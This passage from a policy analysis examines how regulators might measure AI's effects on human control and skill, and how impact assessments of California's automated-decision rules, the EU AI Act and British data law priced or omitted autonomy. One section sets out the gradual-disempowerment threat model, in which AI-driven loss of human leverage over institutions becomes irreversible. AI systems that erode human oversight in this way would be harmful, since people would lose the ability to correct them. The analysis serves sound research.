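Other colonoscopy studies tend to be reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection rates held up over three years of AI use, and an editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better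 examinations on their own, but the study included only six doctors. Sánchez classes the benefit of AI for detection as demonstrated and the Polish drop as a signal that needs testing, but his review does not include the Norwegian trial.

A tool can also keep people from gaining a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a code library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work.

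Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable programmers may just have asked better questions. Still, if the pattern holds, a rule on how assistants work in training could protect skill while giving up much less than a ban would.

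The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up over the following month. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, which is not how a sensible employer trains people. Such trials are also difficult to run. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35 percent of the participants who were not allowed to use AI used it anyway. METR had a related problem when developers refused to work without AI.

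In the logic-puzzle experiment, too, participants who requested help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a larger and longer study, has more mixed results. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. The study found no such link among users on the rosters of two major competitions, and among recent entrants who reached one of those competitions, those who shifted more towards AI tended to perform better without it. This is probably because contests that ban AI select for people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practice. Exams without AI may therefore protect a profession's standards even if they do not help the people who fail.

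*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence remains patchy. AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but show them using skills they already have, while researchers can observe learning in experiments, but only on a small scale. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning across society. A regulator concerned about loan officers would have to extrapolate from studies of doctors who look for growths on a screen and programmers who spend half an hour with a new library. It would do better to have some officers judge old loan files without AI, using cases where the lender already knows who repaid.

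### Joint control over institutions

Joint control is the hardest of the three to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

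If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, firms and governments depend less on people. Those that insist on keeping people in charge then lose out to those that don't, so the change doesn't require anyone with bad intentions or an AI system that seeks power. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

Losses in one area also spread to others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying against limits on AI. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. In the final stage, people may still be comfortable but can't command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could be effectively irreversible and might end in extinction.

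There is good evidence that the US economy currently depends on people as workers and consumers. Workers have received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence that governments neglect citizens they don't need. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because oil revenue replaced taxes but not human officials, soldiers or judges.

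Firms are also adopting AI quickly. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in which the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. But these figures don't distinguish firms that translate emails with AI from firms that let AI choose their suppliers, and they don't show that anybody lost influence. The recent fall in American workers' share of output is also consistent with a loss of influence, but workers can receive a smaller share of income without having less influence over decisions.

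Kulveit and colleagues offer reasoning and historical examples, but no measurements, for the later steps, in which institutions stop responding to people and cannot be made responsive again. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so that assumption seems safer than the assumption that voters, unions and courts would fail to react over the years a gradual process takes.

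*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower people, and that permanent disempowerment requires them to also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. A regulator can apply that test to a single market. If most lenders buy their models from two vendors, it can ask how long a bank would need to switch vendor or to lend without a model, and whether supervisors could order a change in the criteria. The public has kept much of its control if the bank would need only a few weeks, but has lost much of it if nobody knows how the bank would make the change, even if every loan decision last year was sound.

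The studies of individuals can't settle this question. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two levels, in which teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer reflects human values. They did not test this link, and could not have done so with a method that rates one conversation at a time.

### Gains in autonomy

AI also gives people control they did not have before. A blind borrower can have an assistant read out a loan contract without having to show it to a relative. An applicant who can't afford a lawyer can use an assistant to understand a refusal and write an appeal. The time these people save is a productivity gain, but their privacy and independence are autonomy gains, which an analyst who looks only for losses will miss. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, had no scale for conversations that left users better able to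 decide, so nobody can work out a net effect from their figures.

One of the better results on access to expertise comes from a trial Sánchez describes, in which an AI system checked the eyes of 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. The system identified 87.2 percent of those with the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it, and no specialist had to read the images on the spot. In a district without an eye specialist, such a check lets a patient find out in time to decide about treatment. But the trial measured accuracy, not how many people got a check they would otherwise have gone without.

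Cheap AI advice doesn't help everyone equally. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Otis and colleagues in which small business owners in Kenya received advice from GPT-4. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those with weaker businesses did worse. People who can't pay for an expert may also find it harder to tell good advice from bad, so a regulator should check what people did with the advice before counting access to it as a gain in control.

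Both gains and losses in autonomy should be judged against what the person would have done without AI. An AI assistant that is worse than a lawyer is a loss for someone who would have hired one, but it may be a large gain for someone who would have given up. As with productivity, reports from satisfied users are not enough to establish a gain. A regulator that requires follow-up and a comparison group before accepting that AI weakens loan officers' skills should require the same before accepting that AI empowers borrowers.

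### Indicators a regulator could collect now

Most of these measures need a baseline. The Polish and Norwegian researchers could look for a change only because the doctors had records from before the software arrived. A lender that automates its last manual decisions next year will lose the equivalent evidence. A regulator should therefore start collecting data before it knows whether it needs a rule, and could later use some of the figures to trigger a review.

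| What it measures | Indicator | Where to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over decisions | Share of decisions that a model makes alone, and share of human reviews that change the result | Lenders' records | An accurate model also leads to few changes |
| Control over decisions | Share of deliberately wrong scores that reviewers catch | Test files at lenders | Reviewers who expect a test take more care |
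| Control over decisions | Share of AI conversations with moderate or severe ratings, by subject | AI companies, using the method of Sharma and colleagues | What users would have done without AI, and what they did afterwards |
| Chosen delegation | Share of users who would delegate the same decision again after six months | Follow-up surveys | People with false beliefs may feel no regret |
| Existing skill | Performance on days without AI | Hospital registries, or loan officers judging old files | Changes in the mix of cases |
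| New skill | Unaided test scores of staff after one and three years | Employers and professional exams | Changes in who joins the profession |
| Joint control | Share of firms using AI | Eurostat and national surveys | How much authority firms hand over |
| Joint control | Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, as Kulveit and colleagues propose | Company surveys | Firms will define "mainly" differently |
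| Joint control | Number of vendors behind most decisions in a market, and the time a firm needs to replace one | Supervisors' requests to firms | Whether officials would use the power they still have |
| Autonomy gains | People who get advice or a service they previously went without, and tasks that disabled users can now do unaided | User surveys with a comparison group | Whether the advice was good |

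## What impact assessments of AI rules have priced so far

Regulators have already had to assess AI rules without indicators like these. California's rules on automated decisions are a useful case because the state's privacy regulator narrowed them partway through and recalculated the totals, which shows how the change affected the figures.

In November 2020 California voters approved a privacy law that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write regulations on 21 topics. One topic was people's right to refuse a firm's use of automated decision-making technology and to find out how the firm uses it. The agency could choose how broad to make these rules.

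The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 proposal covered technology that replaces human decisions or "substantially facilitates" them. Californians could have refused its use in significant decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing, and in some kinds of profiling, including for targeted advertising. There were exceptions for firms that, for example, let people appeal a significant decision to a qualified person. The proposal also required annual cybersecurity audits, required firms to assess privacy risks before using personal information in risky ways, and updated the agency's existing regulations.

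### How economists reached $835 million

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the package would cost firms $3.5 billion in its first year. They attributed $835 million of this to the automated-decision rules, which they expected to cost $125 million to $250 million in each later year.

The economists assumed that each firm would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, which at $91.14 an hour would cost between $21,874 and $32,810 per firm. They did not know how many of the 52,326 firms subject to California's privacy law used the technology in ways the rules covered, so they calculated the total cost for a quarter, half and all of them and took the average.

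| Share of firms covered | Number of firms | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1,431 million |
| Average | | $835 million |

Only the wage and the total number of firms came from data. The economists based the hours on their understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. Averaging the three scenarios amounts to assuming that 58 percent of firms were covered. Behnke and colleagues acknowledged these limits and the difficulty of separating the new work from what firms already had to do under existing privacy rules or would have to do under Colorado's AI law. But the totals still included the result as a single figure and left out the rules' benefits.

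The calculation also leaves out the main cost in the loan example, the time of the loan officers who decide cases when applicants refuse the model. Behnke and colleagues counted the developer time needed to build notices and opt-out systems, but they had no separate entry for the staff who would then make the decisions, or for any accuracy or speed that firms would lose. The calculation also did not depend on how many people would opt out, although an estimate of that number would have helped with both the costs and the benefits. The assessment therefore priced some of the compliance work but did not compare AI's productivity with people's autonomy, since it had no figure for either.

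### Benefits in dollars and benefits in words

The only benefit the economists priced was a reduction in cybercrime, worth $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. They attributed all of it to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. For the automated-decision rules, they wrote that no data existed to estimate the benefits in dollars.

Taken alone, those rules had a first-year cost of $835 million and no priced benefit. A breakeven analysis could start from that cost, which is about $21 for each Californian. The updates to existing regulations cost $369 million and also had no priced benefit. Behnke and colleagues expected the updates to save consumers time, which analysts can often price, as the Home Office did with British police time.

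The economists described the benefits of the automated-decision rules in words, over about two pages. They expected people to be better informed and to opt out more often. They also expected firms to discriminate less in hiring, show fewer advertisements from low-quality sellers, and be less able to set prices by profiling their customers. Less discrimination would improve people's health and give firms a more diverse and productive workforce.

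Much of this concerns discrimination and data quality. Elsewhere, the economists named greater control over personal information as one of the rules' main benefits, but they did not say how many decisions people would gain control over, or how much that control might matter to someone refused a loan. They also did not discuss whether staff would lose the skill to decide. Two sentences appear twice in the same paragraph, which suggests that nobody checked this part as closely as the cost tables.

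The omission also affected the forecasts for California's economy. The economists fed their cost and benefit estimates into a model that calculates effects on investment, output and jobs. Since the automated-decision rules had no priced benefit, they entered the model only as a cost and could only lower the forecast. Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that the long-run gains would have looked much larger if they could have included the unpriced benefits.

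State law required the California Department of Finance (2024) to review the assessment. The department's chief economist broadly accepted the method but questioned several results, including a forecast that investment would be almost 36 percent higher by 2036. She asked for more detail on jobs by industry and an explanation of the tax revenue figures. She did not comment on the unpriced benefits.

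California's standard form also treats costs and benefits differently. It calls for the total cost of a regulation, but states that the law encourages, and does not require, a dollar estimate of the benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* describes the unquantified benefits as "much more significant" than the costs. That may be right, but readers can't check it from anything on the form.

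### Doubts about the cybercrime figure

Behnke and colleagues started from the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven types of cybercrime, including ransomware and identity theft. They projected that without the rules these losses would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They then assumed that victims report only 20 percent of losses, and that the audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6 percent of the true total. For 2036, the calculation is:

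$105.2 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion

All three inputs are open to doubt. The projection assumes that reported losses will grow about 44-fold in nine years. It implies that Californians would lose more than $500 billion to these crimes in 2036 alone, whereas they reported losing about $2.2 billion to all internet crime in 2023.

Part of the problem may be how the economists calculated growth. They divided each crime's total percentage increase between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years. For a loss that triples in seven years, this gives 29 percent a year, but the compound rate is 17 percent. The steepness of the projection suggests they then compounded the higher rate.

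The 20 percent reporting rate came from the victims of a single ransomware group, Hive. Behnke and colleagues had no figures for other crimes, so they applied the 20 percent rate to all seven. A firm that has wired money to a fraudster may be more likely to contact the FBI, because it hopes to get the money back.

The 12.6 percent figure comes from a 2023 IBM survey, in which data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations that largely failed to comply with cybersecurity rules. But these organisations may also have older systems or fewer security staff, and IBM did not test whether requiring a firm to do an audit reduces the cost of its breaches. Behnke and colleagues considered the figure conservative because California suffers more cybercrime than any other state and data breaches cost more in the United States than in any other country.

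The package as a whole may still have been worth its cost, since the benefits in the final estimates would exceed the costs even if they were overstated by a factor of 50. But the treatment of autonomy looks inconsistent. The economists applied one ransomware group's reporting rate to every kind of cybercrime for a decade. They could have made an equally rough estimate of how many people would refuse an automated decision and given a range for what the choice was worth to them.

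### The narrowing of May 2025

On 4 April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules, and on 1 May it approved a revised draft for public comment. Privacy World (2025) reports that Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, described the automated-decision part as "cut to the bone".

The most important change narrowed the definition of the technology, so the rules no longer covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, only those that replace or "substantially replace" them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that a tool substantially replaces a decision if the firm uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

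In the loan example, if the model decided alone, the lender would still have to let the applicant refuse the model or appeal to a person. But the rules on automated decisions would not apply if a loan officer read the model's score, looked at the file and approved the result.

Consumer groups expected firms to exploit this. A researcher at TechEquity, quoted in Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025), warned that an employer could exempt itself by claiming that its system did not substantially replace human decisions. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* similarly argues that firms may have people monitor decisions in name only. The agency's three conditions partly address this concern, because someone who merely clicks "approve" does not meet them. But the conditions cover what reviewers know,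 read and are allowed to do, and a loan officer could meet all three while deferring to the score almost every time. The medical trials in which a model's bad advice misled trained physicians suggest this worry is realistic.

The board made other cuts as well:

- It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions.
- People lost the proposed right to refuse profiling for advertising, and profiling at work, in education and in public places.
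- Firms no longer had to notify people of their rights after an automated decision went against them.
- A separate duty to check that certain technology for identifying or profiling people by their physical traits worked and did not discriminate disappeared.

According to Privacy World, the agency expected the changes to cut the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83 percent and the first-year cost of the whole package by 64 percent, or about $2.25 billion.

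The 83 percent saving comes almost entirely from a new assumption about how many firms the rules covered. The agency lowered the share from an averaged guess of 58 percent to 10 percent, or 5,233 firms, based on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology. At the original average of about $27,300 per firm, this cuts the total cost from $835 million to $143 million. The estimated saving could be far too high or too low, and it does not seem to include any saving from the lighter duties on firms still covered.

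If the estimates are right, about 25,000 firms no longer had to comply and saved about $690 million in the first year. The agency did not publish an estimate of how many Californians lost the right to refuse, or how many decisions this affected. In its final economic statement, it listed more control and less discrimination among the benefits, much as it had before the cuts.

### Why the board narrowed the rules

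The agency narrowed rules that had a large cost and no priced benefit. The public record contains several explanations for the narrowing besides the missing price, and they fit some of the changes better.

Officials repeatedly said they were making changes to simplify implementation for businesses. They also wanted to bring the rules closer to Colorado's and the EU's, and to focus on higher-risk uses. They said they might revisit the definition later. Compliance costs clearly mattered to them, but we can't tell from this whether a dollar figure for autonomy would have outweighed those costs.

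According to Perkins Coie's *CPPA Signals Significant Revisions Ahead*, board member Alastair Mactaggart feared that the rules were so broad they would cover a map application that directed someone to an emergency room. Another member, Drew Liebert, raised the case of software that assigns a food order to the nearest driver. Urban thought the rules should protect civil rights and not try to prevent everything people find creepy. A price on autonomy would not have answered these objections, because people lose little control when a map suggests a route.

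Consumer Watchdog reports that Mactaggart thought the board was exceeding its authority under the statute. Consumer Reports told the agency that the rules were well within its authority, and cited surveys in which Americans were uncomfortable with algorithms in several high-stakes situations. MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* describes a concern that the risk assessments might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make firms express opinions. That concern could explain why firms no longer had to include their weighing of harms and benefits in the reports the government may inspect, but not why the board dropped tools that facilitate decisions from the rules. According to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, Urban said that litigation risk was not the standard she was worried about.

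Political and industry pressure may have contributed to the board's decision to narrow the rules. The agency received more than 1,664 pages of written comments. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, reminded it that the 2020 ballot measure required attention to the effect on business and innovation. After the April meeting, Liebert said critics should see that the agency was listening. Consumer Watchdog blames the result partly on "unrelenting industry opposition". Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he was pleased with the decision, but his letter came after the April vote and so can't have caused it. He may have pressed the board earlier, or the letter may have discouraged the board from changing course.

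Some of the pressure was to clarify the rule, not weaken it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* lists a request to clarify what "substantially facilitate" meant, so that the rules would focus on the riskiest uses. The board could have met that request by keeping the phrase and defining it more tightly.

The CPPA had one year to finish the process before it would have to start again, so the board had a reason to settle for rules that could pass. Members also removed the term "artificial intelligence" to leave the legislature room for a broader law, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit*.

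Industry opposition and concern about overbroad drafting are plausible influences on the board, and both would have existed whatever the assessment contained. No published statement shows a board member weighing money against people's control over decisions. The lack of a figure for that control had a more modest effect. It let the board announce a saving of $2.25 billion without stating what Californians would give up for it.

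The written description of the benefits did little to constrain the choice among alternatives, because it did not indicate how much protection each version provided. In 2024 the economists had assessed a less stringent version of the automated-decision rules that would have covered 20 percent fewer firms. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, officials rejected the weaker options, saying they would be neither more effective nor equally effective and less burdensome. A year later the agency adopted rules that by its own estimate covered 83 percent fewer firms, and again found that no alternative was better.

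### The final totals

The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*, they took effect on 1 January 2026, and firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The agency's final estimate was $4.8 billion in costs and $282 billion in benefits over ten years.

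| Part of the package | Ten-year cost | Ten-year priced benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3,438 million | $282 billion, shared with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | Included above |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | None |
| Updates to existing rules | $328 million | None |

Before the changes, the estimated ten-year cost was $9.7 billion. Some of the fall came from reclassifying costs. The agency decided that all firms should already be using a recognised cybersecurity framework under existing law, so it moved part of the audit costs into the baseline.

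The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion even though the rules had become weaker. The agency attributed this to the continuing reduction in cybercrime once the audits were fully in place. But it had also moved the ten-year period from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. Dropping the $1.5 billion for 2027 and adding the $111 billion for 2037 would alone have raised the total to about $295 billion. The later period therefore accounts for the whole increase, and the delay in phasing in the audits probably explains why the total was $282 billion rather than about $295 billion.

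The agency does not appear to have updated the alternatives in the same way. In its final statement, it credits the stricter alternative with $186 billion in benefits, the same total as for the original proposal over the earlier period. The adopted rules therefore seem to bring $96 billion more in benefits than the stricter alternative, largely because the two totals cover different years. They also cost $3 billion less than the alternative the agency had called less stringent.

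Business groups disagreed about the outcome. A lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce called the May draft a "step in the right direction", but in July CalChamber (2025) predicted that even the final rules would significantly harm the state's economy. CalChamber may be worried about more than the estimated $448 million, which excludes the cost of having people make the decisions.

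IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* notes that the $282 billion in estimated benefits comes largely from reduced crime. The assessment put no dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules. Being in the same package helped those rules because the headline total hid this gap. If a future board considered repealing only those rules, an assessment using the same method would show savings for firms and no dollar loss for anyone.

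### The EU and Britain

When the European Commission assessed its proposed AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance. It estimated that an organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Unlike the Californian economists, the Commission put a price on human oversight, but it described the benefit to people's rights only in words.

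Those words seem to have influenced the Commission's choice. It preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems to a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, although the label would have imposed much lower costs. It could not have reached that conclusion from the priced effects alone. It also rejected binding requirements for all AI systems because it thought they would burden low-risk uses too heavily. Sorting systems by risk gave the written argument some structure, because officials had to explain why credit scoring, for example, belonged in one group and a spam filter in another.

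In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax some of these requirements in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The proposals included delaying the rules for high-risk systems and ending firms' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. Another proposal would make it easier for a firm to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision.

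The €5 billion covers many laws, so most of it has little to do with AI. It consists of savings to organisations, with no deduction for a bank clerk who understands the model less well or an applicant who finds a decision harder to contest. The Commission argued qualitatively that its changes would preserve the protection of fundamental rights, but it did not carry out a full impact assessment, so there was no detailed comparison of options in which to test that argument.

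Britain has also loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more legal grounds to make significant decisions by purely automated means, although decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. Organisations must tell people about any significant automated decision and let them put their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

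As with the Digital Omnibus, the unpriced effect here is mainly a drawback of the change. The government's £10.6 billion estimate left out privacy and data rights, so it would have been the same whether the new rules on automated decisions greatly weakened people's control or left it untouched.

But ministers kept the right to human intervention, which costs firms money and added nothing to the priced benefits. They must have had other reasons, perhaps including a wish to keep personal data flowing freely from the EU, which requires the Commission to judge British data protection adequate. They dropped the requirement to keep the police records discussed earlier. The Home Office priced the officers' time and dismissed the records' deterrent value without pricing it, but it at least gave a reason, which a critic could test by checking how often investigators had used the records to catch someone.

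## Why gradual and widely spread losses are undercounted

California's economists had no price for autonomy, so their valuation of the rules' effects did not include it. Gradual or widely spread losses can also look small because of problems at other steps of the analysis, and most of these problems would remain even if a regulator found a good price for autonomy.

### Small decisions that add up

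Agencies normally assess one rule at a time. The economist Alfred Kahn described the danger of deciding piecemeal in a 1966 article on the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the railway to Ithaca, New York. Trains ran in any weather, but when conditions were good many people drove, flew or took the bus. No single trip affected whether the trains would survive, but together those trips left the railway short of revenue, and it stopped carrying passengers. Kahn thought that travellers would have paid something every year to keep the service, but nobody had offered them that choice. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he argues that a hundred people may each make the same small choice even though they would have rejected the combined result if asked.

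Borrowers could lose loan officers in the same way. Each picks the lender that answers fastest and assumes that a bank with loan officers will still be there when they need one. When a borrower with a steady salary takes an instant loan, the bank loses some of the income that pays for loan officers, whom a self-employed borrower may need. An analyst who asks people only what their own access to a loan officer is worth will miss this effect on others.

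Nearly half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. The ecologist William Odum pointed out that nobody had planned this loss, which came from hundreds of separate decisions about small plots. A financial regulator could similarly allow fully automated decisions for credit cards, then car loans, then mortgages. In its first two assessments, it could truthfully note that human beings still made the decisions on other kinds of loans. If each rule had an annual effect of $60 million, all three might also avoid the full analysis that a single rule with a $180 million effect would need.

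Adding up the three assessments afterwards would not solve the problem. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) warns that agencies use different baselines, periods and methods, and that summing two rules with overlapping effects overstates both their costs and their benefits. For autonomy, the sum could easily be too low, because losing all three ways to reach a loan officer is more than three times as bad as losing one while the others remain. The regulator would have to compare the combined effect of all three rules against a world with none of them.

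### Baselines that move

Repeated reviews can hide a loss because of how each one sets its baseline. The Office of Management and Budget says that if firms have complied with an old rule less than expected, an agency should measure a new rule against actual compliance. This is sensible for choosing what to do next, since no decision made today can change the past, but it means each review starts from whatever the previous ones left and can omit losses that have already happened.

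Suppose loan officers decide every application today, and a regulator reviews the market every five years, accepting any change that removes no more than a fifth of the remaining human decisions. If each change removes the full fifth, people decide only about 33 percent of applications (0.8⁵) after five reviews, though no single change exceeded the limit. The loss also appears to be slowing, because the share falls by only 8 percentage points at the fifth review, from 41 to 33 percent, compared with 20 points at the first.

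A lower baseline can sometimes favor autonomy. If the regulator later proposes restoring human review, it compares the proposal with a market that has hardly any, so the whole restoration counts as a benefit. But restoring review will cost more by then, because lenders will have to hire and train people for a job they had almost abolished. Moving baselines do the most harm when a regulator is deciding whether to allow another reduction in human review.

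### Discounting slow harms

Discounting shrinks only effects that have a monetary value, so it matters most to a regulator who has managed to put one on autonomy. The US has two discount rates, 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. A loss of $100 in year 30 is worth about $13 today at 7 percent, $41 at 3 percent and $55 at 2 percent, the rate in the withdrawn 2023 revision.

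The effect on a decision can be large. Suppose an agency considers repealing the right to human review of loans. Lenders would save $120 million a year from the start. The agency estimates that the resulting loss of control and skill would be worth $10 million in the first year and would grow by $10 million a year, reaching $300 million in year 30. (The growth in the loss is invented, like the other loan figures.)

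| Discount rate | Lenders' savings over 30 years | Autonomy loss over 30 years | Net benefit of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 million | $4,650 million | −$1,050 million |
| 2% | $2,688 million | $3,141 million | −$453 million |
| 3% | $2,352 million | $2,610 million | −$258 million |
| 7% | $1,489 million | $1,334 million | $155 million |

The repeal fails at 3 percent and passes at 7 percent, with the same forecast. The two sides are equal at about 5 percent.

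The number of years the analysis covers matters even more here. Over ten years, lenders would save $1,200 million and the autonomy loss would come to $550 million, so the repeal would pass even without discounting. Officials used a ten-year period for both the Californian rules and the British data law.

Economists have good reason to discount future costs and benefits, because money saved today can be invested, and a regulator who ignored this would spend too much on distant problems. Discounting also reduces the weight given to slow gains from AI, such as a medicine that reaches patients in 2050. So it counts against autonomy only when the savings from a rule come early and the loss of autonomy comes late, which is likely to be common with automation.

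### Standards that adapt

People who get used to a loss may be willing to pay less to reverse it, as borrowers who have dealt only with automated lenders might. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Their usual example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose 20 million loan applicants would each pay $7 a year for the right to refuse an automated decision. That makes the right worth $140 million a year, more than the $120 million it would cost. The regulator doesn't adopt it, and surveys applicants again ten years later. By then most applicants have never dealt with a loan officer, and they would pay an average of only $4. The right is now worth $80 million and fails the cost-benefit test, although it would give each applicant as much control as before.

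The analyst should accept the lower figure if applicants have learned that the model treats them fairly. But applicants may not know what a conversation with a loan officer could change. The analyst could test this by surveying borrowers who have recently dealt with both the model and a loan officer. If they would pay much more than borrowers who have only known the model, unfamiliarity probably explains part of the difference, though people who sought out a loan officer may have cared more to begin with. People who have never used an AI assistant may likewise undervalue its benefits.

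### Who supplies the figures

Agencies depend on outsiders for much of their evidence, and some outsiders have far more reason to provide it than others. If 400 lenders share the $120 million cost, each loses $300,000 a year and can justify paying a consultant to document it. If 20 million applicants share a benefit of the same size, each gains $6, which is too little to justify spending an evening writing a comment letter. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups organise badly because each member's share of the benefit is small and doesn't depend on whether they helped, so most leave the work to others.

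An agency can therefore expect detailed figures on costs and fairly general statements about control. Consumer groups supply some of the missing detail. In California they submitted surveys showing that people were uncomfortable with algorithms, but it is hard to weigh discomfort against an accountant's estimate of costs.

### Experiments on numbers and choice

Even when the evidence is complete, the official making the final decision must often compare a number with a description. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, on how people make such comparisons. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

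In nearly all the experiments, participants chose between two options, each better on one dimension. The researchers randomly varied which dimension appeared as a number and showed the other as words, icons or a bar meant to convey the same information. If the format had no effect, the two groups would have made much the same choices.

| Choice | Option | Chosen when its stronger dimension was a number | Chosen when the other dimension was a number |
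|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated but more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Higher management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Engineer to promote | More likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker to hire, with a real bonus | Higher maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Park to fund | Greater benefit to the community | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Charity, with a real donation | Better financial score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

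The promotion experiment is the most useful for regulators because it had two extra groups. Participants chose between an engineer more likely to advance and one more likely to stay, and the instructions gave the percentage each phrase stood for. When both qualities appeared as numbers, 27.9 percent chose the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 32.7 percent when both appeared in words, which is not a significant difference. The choice shifted only when one quality appeared as a number and the other in words.

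The numbers in these experiments were mostly scores, grades and percentages, not sums of money. A regulator might therefore reduce the imbalance without putting a price on autonomy, for instance by reporting how many applicants would lose the right to refuse. The figure would not have to be exact, since numbers kept their advantage when participants saw a range.

Chang and colleagues think numbers have this influence largely because people find them easier to compare. When they replaced scores of 75 and 25 out of 100 with the equivalent 51 out of 68 and 23 out of 92, the advantage of the numeric dimension disappeared. People who felt comfortable with numbers were also more strongly affected, but actual skill with numbers made no clear difference.

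The experiments gave less support to simpler explanations of the effect. Participants did not think a quality was more important because it had a number. The *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* report that 77.6 percent of participants in one experiment correctly saw that the gap between the options was the same size on both dimensions. In another, making people wait ten seconds before choosing did not remove the effect. In the hiring experiment, the bonus depended on results in a trivia quiz, which the maths scores predicted better than the other scores did. Participants earned 6 percent less when the other scores were the ones shown as numbers.

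None of this shows how regulators behave, since the participants were mostly online workers who spent two or three minutes on a choice, along with visitors to campus laboratories and a national sample of American adults. An official has weeks to decide, colleagues who object, and written instructions to consider unpriced effects, which might weaken the influence of numbers. But economists tend to be comfortable with numbers, and the effect was stronger among participants who were too.

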